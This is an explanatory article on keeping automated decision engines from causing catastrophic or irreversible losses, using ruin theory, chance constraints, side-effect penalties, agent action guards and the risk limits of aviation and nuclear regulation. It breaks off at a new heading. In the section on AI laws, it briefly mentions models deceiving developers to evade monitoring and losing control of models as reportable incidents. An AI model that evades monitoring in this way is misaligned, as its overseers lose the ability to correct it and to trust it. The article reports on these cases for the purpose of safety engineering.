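# Bounding tail risk in automated decision systems: defining, limiting and excluding catastrophic outcomes

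## Why the best average choice can still lead to ruin

Tail-risk bounding is a method for keeping automated decisions from causing irreparable losses. It applies to decision engines, which are software that chooses actions by scoring options against an objective, without a person deciding each case. Banks use them to set credit limits, electricity companies to schedule power plants, and trading firms to place orders. Most of the losses they cause are small and frequent, but a few are enormous and extremely rare. These few make up the tail, or extreme end, of the loss distribution. The tail includes catastrophic outcomes, which are losses that exceed a stated severity or cannot be reversed, and which the designers want the system never to cause.

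Designers usually build an automated decision system to pick the option with the best average result. This rule works well for many decisions, but it can bankrupt a firm that always follows it.

### The parts of a decision engine

An engine starts from a list of options, the actions open to it. A model attaches predicted outcomes to each option, with a probability for each outcome. An objective turns those outcomes into a single score, most often the expected value, which is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The feasible set holds the options that remain once the engine has removed those it may not take, and the optimiser searches that set for the highest score. With F for the feasible set and R(x) for the uncertain result of option x, the optimiser's task is to

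maximise E[R(x)] over all x in F.

Bounding changes the feasible set F but not the objective. The designers first define the catastrophe, for instance a loss larger than the firm's capital. They then set a limit on either the exposure (how much the firm could lose if the bad event happened, whatever its probability) or the probability of the loss. The engine removes every option that breaks the limit, and the optimiser then compares the rest, so no gain, however large, can bring back a removed option. If no option passes, the engine takes a fallback action that the designers chose beforehand.

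### A firm with two options

Suppose a firm has capital of 20,000, in any currency, and its automated system repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A gains 10 almost every time but loses 50,000 once in 10,000 decisions, on average. Option B gains 4 on average and never loses more than 100. The firm pays its owners whatever it holds above 20,000, so its capital never grows past that figure.

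The expected value of A is 0.9999 × 10 − 0.0001 × 50,000 = 4.999, and that of B is 4, so an engine that maximises expected value always chooses A.

The large loss is two and a half times the firm's capital. Each decision has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding it, so the chance of at least one such loss in n independent decisions is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That chance is 9.5% for 1,000 decisions, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99% for 50,000. An engine that decides once a minute makes about 10,000 decisions a week.

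### Many firms in parallel, one firm over time

The average is arithmetically correct. Imagine 10,000 firms that each take option A once. Typically 9,999 of them gain 10 and one loses 50,000, which leaves the group 49,990 ahead, against about 40,000 if they had all taken B. Somebody who owned all the firms and could cover the one loss from their pooled funds should prefer A. A single firm that takes A 10,000 times in a row has no other firms to cover its loss. When the loss comes, the firm goes bankrupt and misses the gains that would have followed. Bankruptcy and death are both absorbing states, which are conditions that nobody leaves once in them.

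With A, the firm makes on average only about 6,320 of the 10,000 decisions before it goes bankrupt or the period ends. At an average of 4.999 each, these yield about 31,600, while B yields 40,000. An engine that compared expected totals over the whole period would therefore choose B, so part of the problem comes from scoring decisions one at a time. But comparing totals wouldn't make the engine safe. Over 4,000 decisions, A has the higher expected total, about 16,480 against 16,000, so the engine would choose A despite a 33% chance of bankruptcy.

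The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards by trial and error. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where somebody destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of about 8,900 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

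A reward process is ergodic when the average over many parallel runs at one moment equals the average over time along a single run. An absorbing state can break this equality because most of the parallel runs are still earning rewards early on, but any one of them will earn nothing more if it continues for long enough.

Ruin can also come gradually. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) let a standard learning algorithm play a betting game. The player starts with 100 and in each round stakes a share of its wealth on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails takes away 40%. If the player stakes everything each round, average wealth grows by 5% a round, but one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so wealth in a typical run shrinks by about 5% a round. *The time interpretation of expected utility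 theory* (2018) makes the corresponding point that a gamble's positive expected value is an average over infinitely many players, to which an individual gambler has no access.

After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers ran the learned policy 100 times, for 1,000 rounds each. The median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. When they repeated the test with a million runs, the mean rose to about 48,010, because a sample that large includes a few of the very rare runs that end with enormous wealth. The algorithm had learned roughly what its objective rewarded, but nearly every player lost almost everything. The researchers then trained the algorithm on the logarithm of wealth instead, and in 100 runs the median was 5,645 and the mean 15,883. This is a toy game, and the exact figures vary with each training run. The logarithm helps because it falls without limit as wealth approaches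 zero. An engine that scored the firm's capital this way would also reject A at any probability of ruin above zero.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that a small risk of ruin that seems reasonable once will seem just as reasonable the next time, and that whoever keeps accepting it goes bust with probability 1. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, and change the available actions until ruin is no longer a possible outcome. They reserve this advice for systemic, irreversible harm such as human extinction, and leave localised losses to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A firm's bankruptcy is usually a localised loss that society can absorb, but it is ruin for the firm, so the arithmetic of repetition still applies to the firm even where their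 policy advice does not. That arithmetic assumes that the risk per decision does not shrink towards zero over time.

### Penalty or exclusion

An engineer who notices the problem may first try changing the objective, keeping A on the list but adding a penalty to the large loss. Suppose the penalty is 10,000, so that the engine counts the loss as 60,000. The table gives the resulting scores with the true probability and with an estimate ten times too low.

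| | Large loss 1 in 10,000 (true) | Large loss 1 in 100,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A, plain average | 4.999 | 9.500 |
| Option A, with penalty of 10,000 | 3.999 | 9.400 |
| Option B | 4 | 4 |
| Option A, under a rule against any possible loss above capital | excluded | excluded |

With the true probability, the penalty makes B score higher than A by a thousandth of a unit. With the low estimate, A scores more than twice as much as B, and the penalty would have to be about 550,000 to reverse that. Nobody can pick the right penalty without knowing the probability, which is the number most likely to be wrong for an event this rare. Even with the true probability, a penalty of 10,000 would no longer be enough to favor B if the everyday gain from A rose from 10 to 11.

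The exclusion rule instead removes any option that could lose more than 20,000. It therefore removes A under either estimate and keeps B, which lowers the firm's average gain by about 1 per decision. The rule works only if the model includes the large loss and gets its size roughly right. If the model had omitted the 50,000 loss, neither the penalty nor the rule would have helped. Someone also has to decide which losses count as possible. An infinite penalty excludes every option with a nonzero chance of catastrophe, and a sufficiently pessimistic auditor will find such a chance in every option, including B.

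In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make a version of this argument about training neural networks. They object to the habit of adding a non-negotiable requirement to the objective with a fixed weight. A constraint sets the level that the system must meet, whereas a weight sets only the rate at which the system trades performance against the requirement, so the resulting level is a by-product. A developer can relax the requirement by lowering the weight, and the change will look like routine tuning.

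Sometimes no weight gives the correct answer. Their example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The correct answer is x = arcsin ε. If one minimises cos x + c·sin x instead, every weight c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which respects the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, and both give a lower value than arcsin ε.

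Ramirez and colleagues also tried a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, met this target, though they concede that a finer search might have found one that did. A method that adjusts the weight during training met it for 15 of 20 settings. When it met the target, its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest.

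Where a quantity is a preference with no clear threshold, a hard limit draws a sharper line than the problem warrants. A limit that holds on training data may also fail on new data, though a penalty offers no better protection there. This suggests that the firm should use a penalty in the objective for losses of up to 100, where trading them against gains makes sense, and a hard limit to exclude losses it would not survive.

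### Where the idea comes from

Insurers got there first. In 1903 the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg modelled an insurance company as a reserve of money that premiums fill steadily and claims drain at random moments. Harald Cramér took the work up again in the 1930s, and the model carries both names. With initial reserve x, premium rate p and claims Y₁, Y₂ and so on, the reserve at time t is

X(t) = x + pt − (sum of the claims up to t),

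and ruin is the moment at which X(t) falls below zero. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* derives the main results. If premiums do not exceed average claims, ruin is certain, whatever the initial reserve. If they do exceed them and the company keeps the surplus, the probability of ruin is below 1. When very large claims are also rare enough, Lundberg's inequality holds:

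probability of ruin ≤ e^(−θx).

The positive number θ depends on the premium rate and the distribution of claims. Each additional unit of reserve lowers the bound by the same proportion.

Option A is less dangerous if the firm keeps its gains instead of paying them out. After 3,000 decisions without the large loss, its capital would reach 50,000, enough to withstand one such loss. The probability that A ever bankrupts the firm is then about 39%, compared with 100% if it pays out its gains. That is still a terrible risk for an extra unit of profit per decision. If B usually gains 10 but loses 100 in about 5.5% of decisions, θ is roughly 0.0094, and with a reserve of 20,000 the bound on the probability of ruin is near 10⁻⁸¹.

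*Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) lists recent work on ruin theory, including work on how to pay the best dividends while keeping the probability of ruin sufficiently small, a problem close to this firm's.

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy applied this concern to investment, under the name "safety first". Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, state his principle as minimising the probability of disaster while keeping expected final wealth at or above the disaster level. If disaster means losing the firm's capital in one decision, Roy's rule selects B. But the rule sets no level of safety that counts as enough, so between two options that meet the wealth condition, it selects the one with a slightly smaller chance of disaster even if the other earns far more.

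The step from minimising the probability to capping it came from work on heating oil. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) studied how to schedule production when demand depends on the weather. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) later recalled that the client, Standard Oil of New Jersey, had a policy of supplying all demand. The modellers first treated the weather as an opponent in a game, but gave that up because it credited nature with "clairvoyant malevolence". They also could not require full supply in every conceivable winter, and the company had already fallen short several times. So they wrote the policy as a rule that had to hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

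*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented its method as a general tool for planning under uncertainty. A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability, and the optimiser looks for the best average among the options that comply. Option A would pass if the limit on the chance of breaking the condition were one in 1,000 per decision, so whoever sets the limit has to consider how many decisions the engine will make.

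*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* calls chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". It compares them with stochastic programming with recourse, which also models the corrective action after a shortfall and its cost. The criticism is reasonable for heating oil, because a planner can respond to a shortage with emergency measures and would want to know what they cost. Chance constraints also limit how often shortfalls occur but not their size, so they treat a loss of 50,000 the same as one of five million. But either loss would bankrupt a firm with 20,000, leaving no corrective action whose cost could be modeled.

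## Deciding what counts as catastrophic or irreversible

The firm with two options could easily define catastrophe, because any loss above its capital of 20,000 would bankrupt it. Most systems have no such obvious line, and their designers can draw one in three ways. They can set a severity threshold and treat any loss above it as catastrophic. They can apply an irreversibility test, which covers any change that is impossible or prohibitively expensive to undo. Or they can list events that must not happen, regardless of the size of the loss.

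### A case for each definition

Suppose a bank with $100 billion in capital loses $2 billion in a morning through ordinary orders placed by its trading engine. A threshold of $1 billion would count this loss as catastrophic. An irreversibility test would not, because the bank can earn the money back. A list of forbidden events would also miss it, because nobody would list buying shares that later fall in price.

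A storage manager, a program that deletes old files to free disk space, might delete the only recordings of a language that has no living speakers. A threshold in money would miss this loss because the recordings had no market price. The list is unlikely to forbid the deletion, since deleting old files is the program's job, so only the irreversibility test catches this case.

A list of forbidden events can include one that has done no harm. Suppose a laboratory robot opens both doors of an airlock at once and closes them again without anything escaping. This causes no harm or lasting change, but the laboratory still wants the robot never to do it, because a pathogen could escape next time. The laboratory can write this rule in one line that a program can check.

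Designers can combine the tests into a wide definition, which covers any outcome that meets at least one test, or a narrow one, which covers only outcomes that meet several. Recent laws on AI mostly use narrow definitions.

### What laws and companies count

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, the AI models that take the most computing power to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to a single incident in which more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or property losses exceed $1 billion.

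According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the model must also be helping to create or release chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the developer's control. The law excludes risks from publicly accessible information or lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

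An earlier draft, described in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, set the threshold at more than 100 people over "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final text halves the number of people and drops "scheme" and "course of conduct". It therefore covers smaller disasters, but fewer of the harms that build up over a series of events.

The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the Californian definition almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage to property.

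The same New York act has a second, wider category, the critical safety incident, which developers must report within 72 hours. It includes losing control of a model, if this causes even one death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception must be reported even if nobody is harmed.

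Both laws require a listed behaviour as well as the numerical threshold, which leaves a gap. Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to set drug doses under doctors' supervision, and a single error kills 200 patients, four times the threshold. The model has not helped to build a weapon, committed a crime without oversight or evaded anyone's control, so the risk of such an error appears to fall outside the definition.

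OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher bar. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company uses this definition to choose which capabilities to test most closely, and a capability has to meet four further criteria:

- OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to the harm.
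- It can measure the capability.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools available in, for example, 2021.
- The harm is "instantaneous or irremediable": people feel it at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

Because of the "or", a sudden harm can qualify even if people could later repair the damage.

OpenAI also uses the lower threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how it meets the new laws, counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident, and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. OpenAI still applied the framework to its newest model on 1 September, in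 *Path to Astra*.

U.S. aviation rules define catastrophic failure without setting a number of deaths. *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would result in "multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane". The next most severe category, hazardous, includes serious or fatal injuries to "a relatively small number" of people other than the flight crew, and engineers have to judge what counts as a small number.

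The older aviation wording, which the training firm Sassofia (2023) sets beside the current one, classed a failure as catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. That is closer to an irreversibility test, because an aircraft that can no longer land safely is beyond rescue before anybody has died. Read literally, it would have excluded a fault that poisoned the cabin air and killed a dozen passengers if the aircraft then landed normally. European guidance now defines a catastrophe by deaths, but adds that engineers should normally treat the loss of safe flight and landing as catastrophic too (Sassofia, 2024).

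| Text | Harm that counts | Counted over | Further conditions | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property | A single incident | Foreseeable risk; behaviour on a short list | Accidents under human supervision; harm spread over many incidents |
| New York State Legislature, RAISE Act | The same | A single incident | The same | The same, and expressly any fall in share value |
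| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No stated unit | Identifiable cause; measurable; net new; immediate or irremediable | Smaller harms; slow harms that people can repair |
| Code of Federal Regulations, large aircraft | Multiple fatalities | One failure condition | None | Damage without deaths; a small number of deaths |

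These texts determine when a company must test, report or add safeguards. A decision engine needs a stricter definition, one that a program can evaluate for every option before the engine chooses.

### Small harms that add up

A model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of 100 incidents would have contributed to 4,000 deaths without crossing California's threshold. The firm with capital of 20,000 has the same problem. If its engine loses 500 on each of 50 decisions in one day, the firm loses 25,000 and goes bankrupt, although each loss was far below the limit.

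Counting deaths per incident still makes sense, because almost any widely used product contributes to more than 50 deaths over a long enough period. A definition that added them all up would put cars and stairs in the same class as nerve gas. The cause of a single explosion is also easier to establish than the cause of a slow rise in a death rate.

The firm doesn't face this difficulty, because it can see all its own losses in its accounts. It can define a catastrophe as total losses above 20,000 over a day, a week or the life of the engine. The designers have to state both the amount and the period.

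### Why waiting can be worth its cost

A planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose an irreversible option too often, even without any dislike of risk. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) found this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a study of whether to develop a piece of wild land. Claude Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

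For example, suppose the storage manager holds an archive that costs 30 a year to keep. At the start of the second year, a court will rule on whether the company needs the archive. There is a 25% chance the court will rule that it does, which would make the archive worth 200. Otherwise the archive is worth nothing. Deleting it today neither costs nor earns anything, so deletion scores 0.

An engine that compares two fixed plans will delete the archive. Keeping it for both years brings in 0.25 × 200 = 50 on average and costs 60, a loss of 10. But the company doesn't have to commit to two years. It can pay 30 now and wait for the ruling. If it then needs the archive, it pays another 30 and gains 200, a net gain of 170 in the second year. If not, it deletes the archive and pays nothing more. The average result is 0.25 × 170 − 30 = 12.5, so keeping the archive for the first year is better than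 deleting it now.

The difference between 12.5 and −10 is 22.5, and economists call it the quasi-option value. Let X be the net benefit of keeping the archive in the second year, which is 170 or −30. Then

quasi-option value = E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0) = 42.5 − 20 = 22.5.

In the first term, the company chooses after it learns X, while in the second it has to choose based on the average. The difference is never negative, because a company that knows X can always do at least as well as one that has to guess. In this example, the difference equals the 30 in storage fees that the company avoids in the 75% of cases in which the archive turns out to be useless.

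We can use the same numbers to define "prohibitive cost". Suppose the company could delete the archive and have a specialist reconstruct it later for a fee c. If the court ruled that the company needed the archive, the company would be left with 170 − c, so deletion would be worth 0.25 × (170 − c). At a fee of 100, that is 17.5, more than the 12.5 from keeping the archive, so deleting is the better choice. The two options are equal at a fee of 120. Above that, the engine should treat the deletion as irreversible for practical purposes, even though a specialist could in principle reverse it.

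Waiting isn't always better. If no ruling is coming, the quasi-option value is zero. If the first year of storage costs more than 42.5, deletion is the better choice despite everything the company might learn. Sometimes the information comes only from acting, as when a firm has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil, and then the value of learning can favour the irreversible step. The argument therefore supports a penalty on irreversible actions, which an engine can include in its objective. A ban needs the separate argument from ruin, that no later gain can make up for the loss.

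### Early formulas for lost options

The archive example depends on somebody knowing what the archive might be worth. Between 2018 and 2020, AI researchers tried to measure irreversibility without that knowledge by counting what an agent could still do after each action.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) proposed relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. For two states s and z, they define the reachability R(s, z) as the highest expected value, over all ways of behaving, of γ^n, where n is the number of steps needed to get from s to z and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the agent can never get to z, the value is 0. If γ is exactly 1, R is simply the best chance of ever reaching z. They then compare the agent's state s with a baseline state b, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

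d(s, b) = (1/N) × the sum, over all N states z, of max(R(b, z) − R(s, z), 0).

The agent's reward falls by β × d, where β is a weight the designer picks. Suppose the storage manager's world has eight possible states, four of which include the archive, and γ is 1. The program can still reach all eight if it does nothing, but only four if it deletes the archive, so deletion gives d = 4/8 = 0.5. Moving the archive to another folder leaves all eight within reach, so d = 0.

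The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. In one small grid-world experiment, a vase rides on a conveyor belt towards a drop, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks there. The agent can then collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt, which removes the difference from the baseline. The researchers avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the state the agent had already reached.

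Alexander Turner and colleagues (2020) replaced states with goals in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and for each goal i they estimate Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward that the agent could still earn for that goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

the sum, over all goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

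which they scale and multiply by a weight. Say the storage manager has two auxiliary goals. The first, studying the language, is worth 6 if the program does nothing and 1 after the deletion. The second, storing new videos, is worth 4 if it does nothing and 6 after the deletion. The penalty is 5 + 2 = 7, or 0.7 after dividing by the total of 10 for doing nothing. The absolute value means that the agent also pays for gaining abilities, which relative reachability ignores. Turner and colleagues wanted this, because an agent that gathers power can be dangerous even if it has destroyed nothing.

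Strictly speaking, almost every action is irreversible, since nobody can unburn fuel or unsend a message. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so losing a temporary log file may count as heavily as losing the archive. Auxiliary goals help only if some of them happen to depend on what people value. Both methods also use weighted penalties, so they have the same problem that Ramirez and colleagues found with fixed weights. A designer could instead set a ceiling on d and exclude every action above it, but would still need a model of the agent's world good enough to compute d.

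### Tests on software agents

A language-model agent working in a browser or on a server has no complete list of states to sum over, so one alternative is to learn irreversibility from experience. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a network to predict which of two observations came first. If its prediction is always right, as with a whole vase and a broken one, there is probably no way back from the later observation to the earlier one.

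Agent developers have mostly turned to a simpler method, in which a model judges each action before the agent takes it. *Magentic-UI* (2025), by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft, describes an agent whose developers mark each type of action as always, never or possibly needing a person's approval. For the "possibly" group, a language model decides case by case, for instance by judging whether a click will complete a purchase.

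In *WebGuard*, Boyuan Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can make this judgement. They collected 4,939 actions on 193 websites, and human annotators labelled each one safe, low-risk or high-risk. Broadly, a low-risk action has minor effects that the user can reverse, and a high-risk action has effects that are serious or hard to undo. The leading models of the time recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Training a small open model on part of the data raised the share it recognised from 20% to 76%, but about 24 of every 100 high-risk actions attempted under this guard would still get through. The researchers judged this too weak for high-stakes use.

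Newer models may well do better than those of 2025. The test also mixes irreversibility with other kinds of seriousness, so a good score would not prove that a model can tell which actions it can undo. The annotators judged by what a website showed them, and a page usually doesn't show whether the company keeps a backup of a deleted account.

*STRATUS* (2025), by Yinfang Chen and colleagues, describes a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. The system is designed around undoing its own changes, so it can roll back a repair that makes the service worse. On two sets of test problems, it fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. These tests measured repair, so they are little evidence of how the system would handle an action that only looks reversible. Still, checking that an undo command works is easier than predicting every consequence of leaving it out.

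### How engineers look for hazards

A definition of catastrophe is of little use to a designer who doesn't know how the system could cause one. Engineers have several methods for finding out, which differ mainly in where the analysis starts.

A fault tree starts from the catastrophe and works backwards. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, asks what could directly cause it, and joins the causes with AND if all are necessary or OR if any one is enough. For the firm, the top event might be an order that could lose more than 20,000. It happens if the engine proposes such an order AND the limit check fails. The check fails if its price data are out of date OR someone has switched it off.

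Suppose the engine proposes an oversized order on 1% of days, the data are out of date on 0.1% and the check is off on 0.2%. If these are independent, the top event has a probability of about 0.01 × 0.003 = 0.00003 a day. But if the engine uses the same price data, and out-of-date prices cause it to propose oversized orders, then one fault is enough to cause the catastrophe. The probability rises to about 0.00102, about 34 times as high. Finding such shared causes is often more useful than calculating the top event's probability.

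A check that has been switched off without anyone noticing is a latent failure. Aviation has had accidents involving such failures. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule from the US aviation regulator, requires aircraft makers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe caused by two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight.

Failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military described in a 1949 procedure, works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists each way that each component can fail and traces the effects upwards. This is thorough for single faults but tends to miss combinations. Many users also rank the results by multiplying three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A fatal fault that is rare and easy to detect then scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10, while a minor fault that is more frequent and harder to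 detect scores 2 × 5 × 5 = 50. This repeats the mistake of the plain average, and the car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the multiplication with a ranking that puts severity first.

Both methods look for things that break. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas describe a method for accidents in which nothing breaks in their *STPA Handbook* (2018); the letters stand for system-theoretic process analysis. The analyst begins with the losses that the owners refuse to accept, then draws who or what controls what, and with which feedback. For every command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

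1. The controller doesn't give the command when it should.
2. It gives the command when it shouldn't.
3. It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops the command too soon or keeps it up too long.

Finally, the analyst looks for situations that could lead to each unsafe command. For example, the firm's engine might send the command "place order", receive the exchange's confirmation late, treat the order as failed and place it again. The firm would then hold twice the position it wanted. The engine, the network and the exchange would all have worked within their specifications, so a list of component failures would not include this situation.

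### Can a definition by consequence replace the list?

The main objection to lists is that they contain only what somebody thought of. The usual reply is that designers should define catastrophe by its consequences, which requires no list of causes. Aviation does this. *AC 25.1309-1*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that the term "failure condition" focuses on the effects of a failure, separately from its causes. A crash is catastrophic whether it is caused by a bolt, a software error or something nobody has seen before.

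The reply works well after the event. If the firm loses 50,000 in a way that nobody predicted, everybody can agree that the limit was broken. The reply works less well beforehand, when the engine has to exclude options. Although the definition covers unforeseen losses, the firm's rule removes only options whose large losses are in the engine's model. That model will usually omit a route to a loss that nobody imagined, just as the list would have.

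Many definitions by consequence still rely on lists. Both state laws require a foreseeable risk and a listed behaviour, and OpenAI requires an identifiable causal path before it tracks a capability. A company can hardly test for a danger that nobody can describe, but these conditions exclude the surprises that defining catastrophe by consequence was supposed to cover. The consequences are also a kind of list, which includes deaths, injuries and property damage but would include the loss of a language's last recordings only if a court put a monetary value on them.

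A definition by consequence still has an advantage when designers can limit the consequence directly, without predicting what would cause it. The storage manager can't destroy an archive that it has no permission to delete, even if it tries to for reasons nobody foresaw. Aviation regulators do something similar for evacuation equipment. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that evacuations vary too much to determine their probabilities, and that the regulator could not define suitable scenarios for aircraft makers to analyse. It therefore exempts this equipment from the usual analysis and instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

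## Setting the limit

The simplest rule, forbidding every option that could cause a catastrophe, would exclude almost every option. Even the firm's cautious option B could cause one, since an exchange could execute the order a thousand times by mistake. Doing nothing is also risky, because the positions a firm already holds can ruin it while it waits. If the rule excludes everything, including the fallback action, it cannot help the engine choose between a risk of one in a trillion and a risk of one in ten.

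In practice, people who adopt a limit of zero treat very small probabilities as zero. This sets an unwritten limit above zero, which may differ from one engineer to the next. Even nuclear regulators, who come close to a limit of zero for the worst accidents, allow some probability of them. In its consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects operators to demonstrate the "practical elimination" of large or early releases of radioactivity. An operator can do this by showing that a release is either physically impossible or, "with a high degree of confidence", extremely unlikely.

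### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known limit comes from aviation. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that US guidance from 1988 limits the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour.

European guidance explains where the number came from. In the accident records of the time, serious accidents with operational or airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all the system failures of an aircraft together could cause one catastrophe per ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that a large aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

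(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000.

The limit is therefore an old accident rate divided by a round number, and it is less strict than it sounds. If an aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year with all 100 conditions exactly at the limit, its chance of a catastrophe would be 0.03% a year, and a fleet of 10,000 such aircraft would have about three catastrophes a year. Whether anyone can show by testing that a failure is this rare is a separate problem.

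### Two levels and the space between them

British nuclear regulation uses an upper and a lower level for each risk. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) calls a risk above the upper level unacceptable unless there are exceptional circumstances. A risk below the lower level is "broadly acceptable", and inspectors generally don't press for improvements. A risk between the two is tolerable, which ONR distinguishes from acceptable. People live with a tolerable risk to gain some benefit, on the understanding that somebody keeps it under review and reduces it where possible.

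The table gives the levels for accidents, with doses in millisieverts (mSv). A person in Britain receives two or three mSv a year, mostly from natural sources.

| Outcome | Upper level, per year | Lower level, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given individual, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Somebody off the site receives more than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
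| 100 to 1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 to 100 mSv | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 to 10 mSv | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 to 1 mSv | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Between the levels, ONR looks mainly at whether the operator has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This is a legal duty that also applies above and below those levels. The operator must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, a test that goes back to a 1949 court case against the National Coal Board. ONR has no formula for "grossly", but for high risks its starting point is a factor of ten, which came from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station.

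Suppose a new valve would remove a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of an accident that would do £5 billion of harm. The valve would prevent £100,000 of harm a year on average, or £3 million over 30 years. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the valve if it cost £10 million. A rule that requires operators to spend up to ten times the harm prevented would make them fit it at any price up to about £30 million.

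The upper level is less strict than a hard limit in an optimiser. Apart from some radiation doses fixed by law, ONR's numbers are guidance for inspectors. An operator above the upper level may continue if it can show that nothing practicable would reduce the risk in the short term and it has a plan to reduce it later. ONR allows this because shutting down some stores of hazardous material would not reduce the risk, as the material would still be there. The designers of an engine can face the same difficulty if their fallback action breaks the limit. They need a rule for that case, such as taking the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe.

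The lower level is also easy to misread. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the edition still in force, calls it the "basic safety objective", which an operator might take to mean that it can stop reducing risk once it reaches that level. In the 2026 draft, ONR renames it the "regulatory focus level" and tells inspectors not to treat it as a target. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the consultation closed on 18 September and the final text is due in December.

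A decision engine could use the same scheme. It would exclude options with risk above the upper level, apply a heavy penalty, say ten times the expected harm, to those between the levels, and compare those below the lower level by their ordinary scores.

### A curve for accidents of every size
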